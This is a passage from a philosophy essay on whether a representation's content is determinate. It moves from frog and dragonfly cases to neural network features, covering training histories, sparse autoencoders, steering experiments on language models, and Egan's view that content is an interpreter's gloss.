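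This could break the tie between "dog" and "snout" even if the two always occurred together, because being a dog explains having a canine snout and not the other way round. It cannot choose between "square" and "equilateral rectangle", since neither explains the other. When two properties explain the rest equally well, Artiga includes both in the content. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, so he accepts that the content of their representation is "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on.

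Shea objects that the property that explains why the others occur together may not be the one the animal needs. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plant explains why these cues occur together with water, but the frog could spawn in any suitable pool, so Shea thinks the frog represents water.

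Artiga might answer that the pitcher plant doesn't belong on his list, because it doesn't explain why spawning succeeds. But that standard seems to rule out "mosquito" too, since a dragonfly would do equally well with any small, nutritious thing it could catch.

### Shea's task functions

For Shea, a task function is an outcome that a system produces reliably in a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilized. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual alive. In the cases that matter here, a state gets its content from the correlation that most directly explains how the system achieves such outcomes, which need not be the strongest correlation. The frog's cells correlate better with dark specks than with flies, but evolution stabilized catching flies, and the correlation with flies explains how the frog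 catches them.

The theory also gives a reason to reject some of the odd disjunctions that had high statistical scores, such as "dog, or one of those two foxes". Even if the frog's ancestors lived on three species of fly, Shea would not accept "species 1, 2 or 3" as the content, because arbitrary disjunctions are generally poor causal explanations. But "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success equally well, and he leaves them tied. He also leaves open whether "fly" covers only certain insects or other flying invertebrates too. He describes the content as "flyish" and does not think such a simple system should have more exact content.

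Artiga wants a theory to give a single content wherever science and common sense do. He rejects the proposal that all the candidates count as content, because scientists would not say that a dragonfly represents a black, small, non-poisonous, nutritious mosquito. This is an objection to combining the candidates into one long content, but less obviously to giving the state several short ones.

In Shea's view, content is less undetermined in systems with more interacting parts. In one example, a state in the prefrontal cortex could represent that most of the dots on a screen are red, or that the overall colour density is mainly red. Another state registers what the reward depends on, and it can be read in the same two ways. Each reading explains the behaviour, but only if we apply it to both states. So even when each of two features has two possible contents, there may be only two acceptable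 ways to interpret the pair, not four.

### What the training signal depends on

Networks don't get functions from natural selection, but Landau and Keren point out that Shea's theory also allows functions to come from learning. Training seems to qualify. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that learns from millions of old cases, each with a credit score from a human assessor. After each attempt, the training program measures how far the network's score is from the assessor's and adjusts the connection weights to reduce the error.

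Now suppose that the ten-image feature belongs to a network that learned from the 100 images to answer "dog" or "no dog". Training minimizes the loss, which is the average error:

L(w) = (1/100) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for an image, f(xᵢ; w) for the network's answer, yᵢ for the correct label, and ℓ for the error on one image. The formula's only information about dogs or snouts comes from the images and labels. If the labellers had marked canine snouts instead of dogs, they would have marked the same ten images. With the same starting weights and image order, training would then have produced an identical network. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer one content to the other.

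But training depends on more than the size of the loss. Suppose the feature receives input from several earlier units. In the simplest form of training, the weight from unit j changes by

Δwⱼ = −η Σ δ(xᵢ) aⱼ(xᵢ),

where aⱼ(xᵢ) is that unit's activation on image i, δ(xᵢ) measures how the loss would change if the feature's total input rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. If one earlier unit responds to snouts and none responds to any other part of a dog, training can strengthen only the connection from the snout unit. We could then say that the feature detects dogs by their snouts. If another unit responds to ears and has the same activation as the snout unit on every image, both connections change by the same amount, and the feature comes to rely on both.

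The causal route from the pixels can therefore separate properties that earned the same reward, as long as they appear in different parts of the image or activate different units. Experimenters who train networks on redundant cues use this to identify the cue a network relies on. That cue is probably the content on Neander's view, but it need not be on Millikan's or Shea's, just as the frog can represent flies by responding to specks. The route also can't separate "square" from "equilateral rectangle", because both properties are present in exactly the same pixels.

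On Shea's account, a system can represent something that doesn't affect it. He discusses the philosopher Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, called kimus. Kimus like the red of the setting sun and climb hills to see it, which keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valleys. Living kimus have never met a predator, and nothing in them responds to one. Shea accepts that they represent the predator-free direction, although Pietroski expected readers to find this absurd. His reason is that the absence of predators there explains why the behaviour persisted.

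If we explain the network's success in a similar way, we may be able to separate "dog" from "snout". Answering "dog" reduced the loss because the label was "dog", and the label was "dog" because a labeller had seen a dog. If the labellers had been marking snouts, the snouts would have explained the labels. On this view, the two training histories give the feature different contents, even though the networks have the same weights and the same activations on every possible image. We could discover the difference only by finding out what the labellers were doing, not by examining the network. Some will take this as a reason to reject the view. Relying on what the labellers were doing also resembles the appeal to a teacher's intentions that caused trouble for Dretske's learning period.

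Buckner instead thinks that a state represents whatever the system would come to track better as it learned from its own failed predictions. If a bird that pecks at pellets would learn to ignore them, its state already represented something other than specks. This account requires a system that keeps learning, which a network with fixed weights does not do. It also requires the candidate contents to differ in a way that could make a prediction fail.

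### Do language models represent text or the world?

A language model learns from text, so a feature that is active in passages about uranium might represent uranium or only a pattern in how people use words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that such features can be about the world under two conditions. The feature must carry information about a thing in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet because people who deal with the world write the text. Most of us also know about uranium only from what others have told us.

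For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns training after the initial training on text. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one, and training then makes the preferred answers more probable. They conclude that this training selects internal states because those states carry information about the facts. The model may still give false answers, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

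Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that training on text alone can sometimes be enough. Any one situation can be described in many ways, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing sequences of words. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such results only in limited domains.

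Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that models acquire functions that concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote his objection that it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" decided whether a model's states are about anything, when the initial training produces most of its abilities. They reply that whether a system's states have content does not depend on how impressive the system is, since many simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but if a feature existed before the later training and hardly changed during it, its usefulness to the judges may not explain why it is there. A weight normally stays as it is until something changes it, unless the training procedure also shrinks weights that do not help.

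*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a different objection, that features represent statistics about which words occur together after the initial training, and that later training redirects them toward human beliefs, not toward the world. The judges' preferences depend on the facts only through what the judges believe. If the judges are always right, truth and their beliefs earn the same reward, but if they are sometimes wrong, training rewards agreement with their beliefs. The reward is one step further removed from the facts in a common method described in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Developers use the judges' preferences to train a second network, the reward model, and the language model then learns from the reward model's scores.

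The frog's case is different because a fly feeds the frog whatever anyone believes about it, whereas a fact the judges have overlooked does not affect the model's reward. So if content depends on what directly explains success, the model's states seem to represent what the judges would approve. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that we should also explain the judges' approval, and that the judges usually approve answers because the answers are true. Including this earlier step favours the view that the states represent the world, but we then need a reason to stop at the facts rather than continue to their causes.

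Othello-GPT is less vulnerable to this objection, since no judge scores its moves. But the rules of Othello determine the board from the list of moves, so "this square is mine" is true exactly when the transcript belongs to a certain large set. No training history could include a case where one holds without the other. Shea's and Artiga's theories at least give a reason to prefer the board. The transcripts in the set may have nothing in common except the position they lead to, and that position explains which moves are legal.

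Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that worldly contents are possible, which doesn't rule out text-based ones. They don't claim to show that each state has exactly one content, and in a footnote they call worries about determinacy misguided in a scientific theory. A feature may help to describe uranium correctly by helping to predict words. An account that allows ties could assign a content to each function, but a strict account would need a rule for choosing between the proximate function (predicting words) and the ultimate one (describing uranium).

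In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some newer models learn from images, language and robot movements together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot act successfully, which is closer to the frog's situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly alien, because its training and standards of success are so unlike ours. If so, the property that best explains a feature's success in training may be one we have no word for, and "dog" and "snout" may both only approximate it.

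## Can experiments on a network separate contents that fit equally well?

Researchers can experiment freely on an artificial network, whereas they can't rerun a frog's evolution. They can show the network any picture, change a feature's activation while the network runs, and follow the connections from the feature to later units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against two mistakes in interpreting such experiments. The first is to assume that a network uses whatever information a researcher can decode from it. In human vision, for example, scientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. The second is to assume that we know what a component does once we know that it affects the output. Several accounts of the component's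 role can fit the same effect.

### Three tests on the ten-image feature

The most direct test uses inputs that have some of the rival properties but not others. The original 100 images already include such inputs for leashes, and they rule out "leash" as the feature's meaning. For snouts, we need new pictures. We could paint over the snout in each of the ten dog pictures and, in separate copies, paint over a patch of the same size elsewhere, in case covering any patch stops the feature from activating. If only covering the snout stops it, the feature needs a snout to activate. To find out whether a snout is enough, we would have to show the network a wolf or paste a snout onto a cat.

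This test can exclude only the meanings that someone thought of. If the feature fires on dogs with hidden snouts and does not fire on wolves, we can reject "snout", but "dog" and "animal with the kind of coat that dogs have and wolves lack" both still fit the results.

A second test changes the feature's activation without changing the picture. Researchers call this steering when they raise or lower the activation, and ablation when they remove it. Suppose the network can only answer "dog" or "no dog", and removing the feature changes its answer from "dog" to "no dog". The network evidently uses the feature, but the result fits all three candidates. If the network treated leashes as evidence of dogs, removing a leash feature would have the same effect.

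We could learn more from a network with more varied outputs, such as one that generates captions. Suppose we raised the feature's activation on a picture of an empty room. A caption about a dog on the rug would count against "leash" but not against "snout", because a network that infers dogs from snouts would also generate a caption about a dog.

The network may normally use the feature even if removing it changes nothing. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads, which move information between words in a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate. Similarly, suddenly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

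The third test traces which later computations use the feature. Suppose a later unit combines it with features for ears and tails before the network outputs "dog". The feature is then one of several signs of a dog, which suits "snout". "Snout" fits even better if the feature also feeds a unit that locates the tip of the nose. If the feature goes straight to the outputs for "dog" and "pet", "dog" is the more natural label. These are reasons to prefer one label, but they don't rule out the other, because a network could combine a dog feature with an ear feature as a cross-check, and it could estimate where the nose is from the presence of a dog.

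The tests also differ in which theory of content they bear on. Changing the picture shows what the feature responds to, which matters most on Neander's view. Changing the activation and tracing the effects shows how the rest of the network uses the feature, which matters more on Millikan's. If a feature responds only to snouts and the network uses it only to recognize dogs, Neander and Millikan will still disagree about its content, and more of these tests won't settle the disagreement.

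### Ties that no test can break

No picture shows a square that is not an equilateral rectangle. Changing the feature's activation does not help either, because anything the network could correctly conclude from "square" also follows from "equilateral rectangle". Tracing might show that the feature feeds a unit for right angles and none for equal sides, but both descriptions imply both properties. Ties by meaning therefore survive all three tests. ("Dog" and "mammal" are not such a tie, since the feature ignores the mammals that are not dogs.)

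Ties by natural law are more complicated, because a network receives pictures or text, which do not have to obey the laws of nature. In Cohen's example, a law ties "aardvark" to a description that includes "nocturnal". No real animal could separate the two, but anyone can write a story about an aardvark that hunts at noon. If a language model's feature fires on the story, it can fire without the word "nocturnal". This shows which words the feature responds to, but not which of the two lawfully connected properties it represents, because the story contains no real aardvark, and among real animals the two properties always occur together.

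### Networks trained on two cues at once

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They trained two kinds of image classifier on sets designed so that colour and shape predicted the correct answer equally well. For example, every triangle was red and no other shape was. After training, they froze the network and fitted a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to test how well each property could be recovered from the activations.

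After training, one property was always easier to decode than the other. Colour was much easier to decode than shape, and in another set of networks shape was easier to decode than texture. In some layers of one network, shape was harder to decode than it had been before training. The properties ranked in the same order in both kinds of network, and that order matched how easily they could be decoded from untrained networks. So the network's starting state favoured colour over shape, although the training data favoured neither.

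Decoding shows what information is present in a network but not whether the network uses it, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested what a network relied on. They used strings of 32 ones and zeros, with an easy cue in one half and a difficult cue in the other. A single layer of a network can extract the easy cue, while the difficult one requires combining several digits. The difficult cue was right 90 percent of the time, and the easy cue's reliability varied between experiments. They then tested the network on strings in which one of the cues no longer predicted anything. Even when the easy cue was right only 80 percent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the difficult cue.

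A network may not use the cue that best predicts what it was trained to predict, which matters for theories that identify content with the best statistical fit to that target. Experiments that separate the cues can rule out the ignored cue as what the network responds to. However, a theory based on function may still count a feature that detects red as representing triangles.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a related case without a tie. A network had to report two unrelated properties of its input through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained network reported both perfectly on inputs it had not seen. But according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025),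 the easy property explained over 50 percent of the variation in activations in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one explained only about 5 percent. Even the units that carried information about the hard property mostly varied with the easy one. If we labelled each unit with whatever explained most of its activity, we could easily miss a property that the network needs for half its task.

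Interventions did separate the two properties. For each property, the 2024 experimenters calculated the difference between the network's activations when the property was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Using the easy property's difference, they could reverse the network's report of that property on every input without changing any report of the hard one. Using the hard property's difference, they could reverse reports of the hard property without changing reports of the easy one. Reports of the easy property changed only when the intervention was extremely large, much larger than was needed to reverse a report of the hard property.

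The method worked because the two properties varied independently and had separate outputs. It would fail for dog and snout in the original 100 images, because the images with dogs are exactly the images with snouts. The average difference between dog and non-dog images is therefore the same pattern as the average difference between snout and non-snout images, so intervening with either one would be the same experiment.

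### Does a new picture reveal an old content?

Suppose we train a network only on pictures from the kennel camera, where every dog faces the lens. We then freeze its weights and show it a dog from behind, and the feature fires. Because the weights are frozen, the feature would have responded this way at any time since training ended, so the new picture reveals a disposition the network already had. Theories of content disagree about whether it also reveals a content the feature already had.

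For Fodor, content depends on what would cause a symbol to occur, including in situations that never arise, so the test gives evidence about content the feature already has. Neander could agree, since the test shows what the system can tell apart. On Dretske's strict definition, if the camera's position counts as fixed, the feature had no content, because "dog" and "snout" fit equally well. It may acquire content once we allow pictures from other cameras. On a theory based on training history, the new picture cannot change the content, because training is over, and it may not reveal the content either. If training gave the feature the function of indicating snouts, its firing on the dog from behind is an error, but we cannot tell that from the firing alone.

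It also matters how strange the new input is. Any input produces some activation, and a response to a bizarre picture may be an accident of how the weights combine. Hermann and Lampinen's results are more convincing than a single odd picture would be, because the same preference appeared in two kinds of network and was already visible before training. We should also keep the weights frozen during the test. If the network keeps learning from pictures of dogs from behind, the experiment may change the response it was supposed to measure.

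### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, combined the first two tests on features of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. They took the features from published sparse autoencoders, which have over 30,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and the labels from an automated system. They chose examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from the study how common the problems are.

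One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee". It fired on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", apparently because both contain the token "coff". The experimenters gave the model the beginning of a sentence about people at a funeral who "lowered the". The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead.

The two results exclude both the drink and burial boxes as the feature's meaning. A feature for the drink should not fire on "coffin". Suppressing a feature for burial boxes should have made the model avoid the subject, but the model chose another word for the same object. The remaining candidates involve spelling. The feature may represent the token "coff", or it may represent "the word 'coffee' or the word 'coffin'". Testing a word such as "coffer" could separate these two, provided the model also splits it so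 that "coff" is a token.

A feature in layer 18 with a similar label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", did much better. It fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, so its content cannot just be an English spelling. When the experimenters amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Several contents still fit, including the drink, words for the drink, and coffee as a topic. The passages do not separate these possibilities, because text about coffee usually contains words for it.

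The table gives these two features and two others from the study.

| Label | What the feature fired on | Contents this counts against | Contents that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | "Coff" in "coffee shop" and "coffin" | The drink; burial boxes | The token "coff"; either of the two words |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | Passages about coffee in three languages | An English spelling | The drink; words for it; the topic |
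| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Text after "cup of" or "drank", even when it was "poison", but not "coffee" alone | Coffee; wine | Something to drink; whatever follows certain phrases |
| References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "Exposure", including in photography | Hazards; influential experiences | The word "exposure"; a broader idea of exposure |

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may occur because the automated label is wrong, the feature combines several human concepts, or the steering does not work properly. An example with tennis shows how hard steering is to interpret. The unmodified model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When the experimenters amplified a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" by a small amount, the answer changed to soccer. The model wrote about tennis only when they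 doubled that amount. Someone who had tried only the smaller amount might have concluded that the feature represented soccer, or sport in general.

### Pain, pleasure and the words for them

Researchers who want to know whether a language model has states like pain face the same problem with higher stakes. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied whether Google's Gemma-2-9B-it has internal states that distinguish pain from pleasure and affect its choices. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They asked it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and told it to maximize its points, which meant choosing 3. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would cause pleasure, with the intensity given as a number or in words.

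The model always chose 3 when the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure. When the prompt gave the intensity as a number, the model chose 2 in 494 of 500 trials for pain and 486 of 500 for pleasure. But when the prompt described the pleasure in words, from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating", the model chose 2 in only 1 of 400 trials. So if the model has a state for pleasure that influences its choices, the influence depends heavily on how the prompt describes the pleasure.

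A linear classifier using the model's internal activations could separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, as early as the first two layers. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen pleasure prompt above a randomly chosen pain prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. Bianco and Shiller also fitted a classifier that used only how often each word and pair of words occurred in the prompt. It scored 0.259, which is worse than guessing, or 0.741 with its answers reversed.

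The gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is weak evidence that the model represents more than wording. The pleasure prompts contain the word "pleasure" where the pain prompts contain "pain", so a classifier that only checked for the word "pleasure" would also score 1.00. The low baseline therefore suggests a problem with that particular classifier, not a limit on what wording can reveal. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored their classifiers on the same prompts. A classifier with thousands of activations and relatively few prompts can usually separate any two groups, even meaningless ones. Bianco and Shiller accept that the result is compatible with strong cues in the wording.

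They also tried to change the model's choice, which they measured by the margin, the model's score for "2" minus its score for "3". The margin was normally 1.25, which corresponds to a 78 percent chance of choosing 2 if those are the only options. They calculated the average difference between the activations for pleasure prompts and for pain prompts, and added multiples of it to the activations in layer 15:

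| Change to the activations | Margin | Chance of 2 over 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Very large push towards pleasure | 2.19 | 90% |
| Very large push towards pain | −0.31 | 42% |
| Removing the pain–pleasure component | 1.125 | 75% |
| Replacing the activations with the average for pain or for pleasure | 1.25 | 78% |

Small pushes had almost no effect. In layer 13 the effect reversed, and a large push towards pleasure made the model less likely to choose 2. Bianco and Shiller warn that very large changes may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, the same worry as with bizarre pictures. A direction that they knew would raise the score for "2" changed the margin by about 50 at the same strength, so the method worked.

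The results count against the view that the pain–pleasure difference has no effect on the choice, but they leave several rival contents possible. Pleasure always went with option 2 and pain with option 3, so the prompts differed in the feeling they described, the word they contained, and the option that carried the feeling. The average difference between pleasure and pain prompts is therefore also the average difference between prompts that attach a feeling to 2 and prompts that attach one to 3. Adding this difference might favour 2 simply because it is partly a signal for "2".

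The design also makes it hard to interpret why the replacement test changed nothing. Pain on option 3 and pleasure on option 2 are both reasons to choose 2, so exchanging one for the other might leave the choice the same even if the model used both. Bianco and Shiller propose better controls, including paraphrases, synonyms, rearranged templates, and arbitrary symbols that stand for pain or pleasure. If the same direction worked for all of these, we could rule out that it represents particular words or digits. It could still represent something broader than pain, such as "something to avoid", and testing for that would require unpleasant things that are not painful.

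### Splitting and absorption

So far we have taken the feature for granted and asked what it represents, but we also have to ask which features exist. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of components rather than simply finding features already marked out in the network, and a different autoencoder may learn a different set.

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h and computes

z = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

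The encoder E, with the function σ, decides how active each component is. The decoder D assigns each component a direction, and the active components' directions add up to a reconstruction ĥ of the original activations. (The vectors b and c are constants that the autoencoder also learns.) In a common version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where the first term measures the error in the reconstruction and S(z) penalizes the use of many components at once. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

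A larger autoencoder often has several specific components where a smaller one has a single general component. A component for mathematics, for example, may split into components for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two components for words beginning with the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. They do not regard this as a serious problem, since both components are easy to identify and can be used together.

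Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome effect when one property is nested in another. Suppose an autoencoder has a component for mammals and one for dogs. If the mammal component is active on all 20 mammals among the 100 images and the dog component on the ten dogs, there are 30 activations in total. The autoencoder can do better by adding the mammal direction to the dog component's own direction and leaving the mammal component inactive on dogs, which gives an equally good reconstruction with only 20 activations. They call this absorption, because the dog component has absorbed the mammal direction.

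They first demonstrated absorption in a small artificial data set with four features that they had built in. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the component for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific feature was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

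In the language model Gemma 2, researchers found a component that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A different component, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction aligned with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as strongly as the main component's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" much more than removing any other component did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the component no longer had a significant effect. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

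Absorption makes it less clear what the general component represents. Judged by what activates it, the S component represents "starts with S, but is not 'short'", so it is correct not to fire on "short". But if we judge it by what it adds to the reconstruction, it represents "starts with S", and not firing on "short" is a miss. The frog raised the same problem. The encoder corresponds to what the frog's cells respond to, and the decoder to how the rest of the system uses them. Dretske's definition would favour the first reading for the imaginary mammal component, since the most specific thing its firing guarantees is a mammal that is not a dog.

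### Is there one right set of features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no size of autoencoder gives a canonical set of components, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they moved components from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some duplicated what was already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller set had been missing something. Of the 1,536 components in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in another with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

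Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their components can often be divided. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 components. It split a component for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E. This happens because training penalises active components. For images of coloured shapes, a small autoencoder might have three components for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A large one can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one at a time. The penalty therefore favours the nine, although six are enough to describe every image.

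The second autoencoder explained only about 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so the analysis into parts is far from complete, and some components may contain something that cannot be divided. These parts also differ from the parts of complex concepts in Dretske's account, since a person can think about Einstein without having a concept of the letter E. Still, the results show that the choice between a coarse set and a fine one depends partly on the autoencoder size a researcher picks. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, and are unsure whether a canonical set exists.

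Even at a fixed size, the components an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 components each on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only those starting values. About 52 percent of the components reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Two components counted as the same if their directions were less than about 46 degrees apart, and a stricter threshold would have made fewer of them stable. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent.

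The unstable components were active less often, affected the model's predictions less, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. But together they occupied much the same region of the space of activations in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, we can describe a position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. The two descriptions use different directions but cover the same plane.

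To see whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 true directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. Components for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run, and they matched the true directions poorly. So the method can fail to identify individual features even when there is a fact about which ones exist. That would be a case of underdetermination. In a real model, nobody chose the features in advance, and there may be no fact about which directions in the plane are the right ones. The experiment does not show whether there is such a fact for GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable component arises in this way.

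Networks can also compute the same thing with different features. A network that has to answer whether exactly one of X and Y is true might have one feature for "X or Y" and another for "X and Y", and answer yes when only the first is active. Or it might have one feature for "X without Y" and another for "Y without X", and answer yes when either is active. The two networks give the same answer for every input, but we can tell them apart by looking at their features. We can't do this in a tie by meaning, because there is only one feature to look at.

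Even if different training runs found the same features, that would not settle the features' contents. If all 96 autoencoders had found the same component for dogs in data from the kennel camera, it would still have fitted "snout" as well as "dog". Conversely, a component that appears in only one run may respond very precisely to a single property. A plausible label also does not show that a component is more than a product of one training run. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, very few components were stable, but some automatic labels still scored highly at predicting when the components fired.

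## Do the facts fix a feature's content, or does the interpreter?

Some features fit several labels equally well in every experiment, yet researchers still give each feature a single label. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks they choose it partly for convenience. In her view, two scientists could agree about everything a group of cells does and still describe its content differently, without either being mistaken, because they want to explain different things. If she is right, there is no point looking for a fact that decides between "dog" and "snout".

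### Content as a gloss

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates Egan's argument with a brain area that is active when people recognize faces. Its activity correlates with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line, which experimenters sometimes use to test face recognition. A scientist could name any of the three as the content. On Egan's view, the only reason to prefer "face" is that it tells readers at once what the research is about.

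Egan's *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* distinguishes the "theory proper" from an "intentional gloss". The theory proper specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps and structures it uses, and what those structures correlate with in the normal environment. In David Marr's theory of early vision, for example, a mechanism smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates how quickly the brightness changes from point to point. Abrupt changes usually occur at the boundaries of objects, so computing this function helps an animal to see. Saying that the mechanism's output represents edges adds the gloss. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability that Marr wanted to explain, but Egan argues that the explanation is complete without it.

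For the ten-image feature, the theory proper would include the weights, the feature's effects on later units, and the fact that it fires on exactly the images that show dogs and snouts. With this information we can predict the feature's value for any image and explain why the network's answers are correct. Adding that the feature represents dogs and not snouts would not let us predict anything more.

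In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan thinks the dispute about the frog shows that scientists choose a content to suit what they want to explain. "Fly" suits explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" suits explaining how the process helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" suits explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works. What counts as an error also depends on the gloss. When a shadow triggers the edge mechanism in poor light, the mechanism computes the same function as always, and we can call the result a mistake only because we have described its output as representing edges.

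### Does indeterminacy make content depend on us?

Orlandi (2026) replies in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that a toad's neurons do represent something, even though we may be unable to say exactly what. Some descriptions are still better than others, because a plausible content has to fit the mechanism, the animal and its environment.

Egan can accept that the facts exclude most candidates, because her theory proper includes facts about the environment. She is concerned with the few that remain. But Orlandi is right that Egan needs more argument to show that the remaining contents depend on us. If the facts leave three candidates, the state might have all three contents, whatever anyone wants to explain. A scientist who writes "fly" would then be reporting one of three contents the state already has. Egan's better argument is that the theory proper already explains everything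 the extra contents would explain.

She also compares describing a mental state by its content to describing a temperature by a number. An object at 20°C has a certain temperature, but it does not contain the number 20. Orlandi doubts the comparison, because it is unclear what would correspond to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The closest match may be two contents that are equivalent by definition. "Square" and "equilateral rectangle" apply to the same figures, as 20°C and 68°F apply to the same temperature. "Dog" and "snout" are less like two scales, because a photograph taken from behind can show a dog without showing its snout.

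Another objection concerns the theory proper, where Egan treats the computation a mechanism performs as a fact about the mechanism. Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that computations can be indeterminate too. A standard example is a device with two inputs whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the device computes "and". If low voltage stands for 1, it computes "or", because the output is then 1 whenever at least one input is. If the scientist's purposes have to settle which it computes, the theory proper depends on the interpreter as much as the gloss does.

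This is less of a problem for an artificial network, because its developers wrote down the arithmetic. But researchers' purposes can still influence what they treat as a feature, for example when they choose the size of a sparse autoencoder. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies likewise think that Egan's realism about vehicles fits uneasily with her pragmatism about content.

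### Same function, different content

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for including content in the theory proper: scientists must use the content to tell one kind of state from another, and something other than their purposes must determine it. He argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques meets both conditions.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks on 200 images of faces and summarized the differences between faces in 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as the texture of the skin. One of the shape numbers, for example, combines the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum,

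r = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀,

where the x's describe the face and the a's are the cell's own weights. In one area most cells responded mainly to shape, and in another mainly to appearance. Both kinds of cell compute a weighted sum, so according to Heemskerk we need their contents to tell them apart.

A defender of Egan could answer that sums with different weights are different functions. If the number 3 describes a certain face's shape and 5 describes its appearance, a cell with weights 1 and 0 responds with 3, and one with weights 0 and 1 responds with 5. Heemskerk replies that the weights seem arbitrary until we know which aspects of a face they correspond to. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what each state correlates with. The study shows that the explanation needs facts about faces, but it is less clear that it also needs the claim that the cells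 represent faces.

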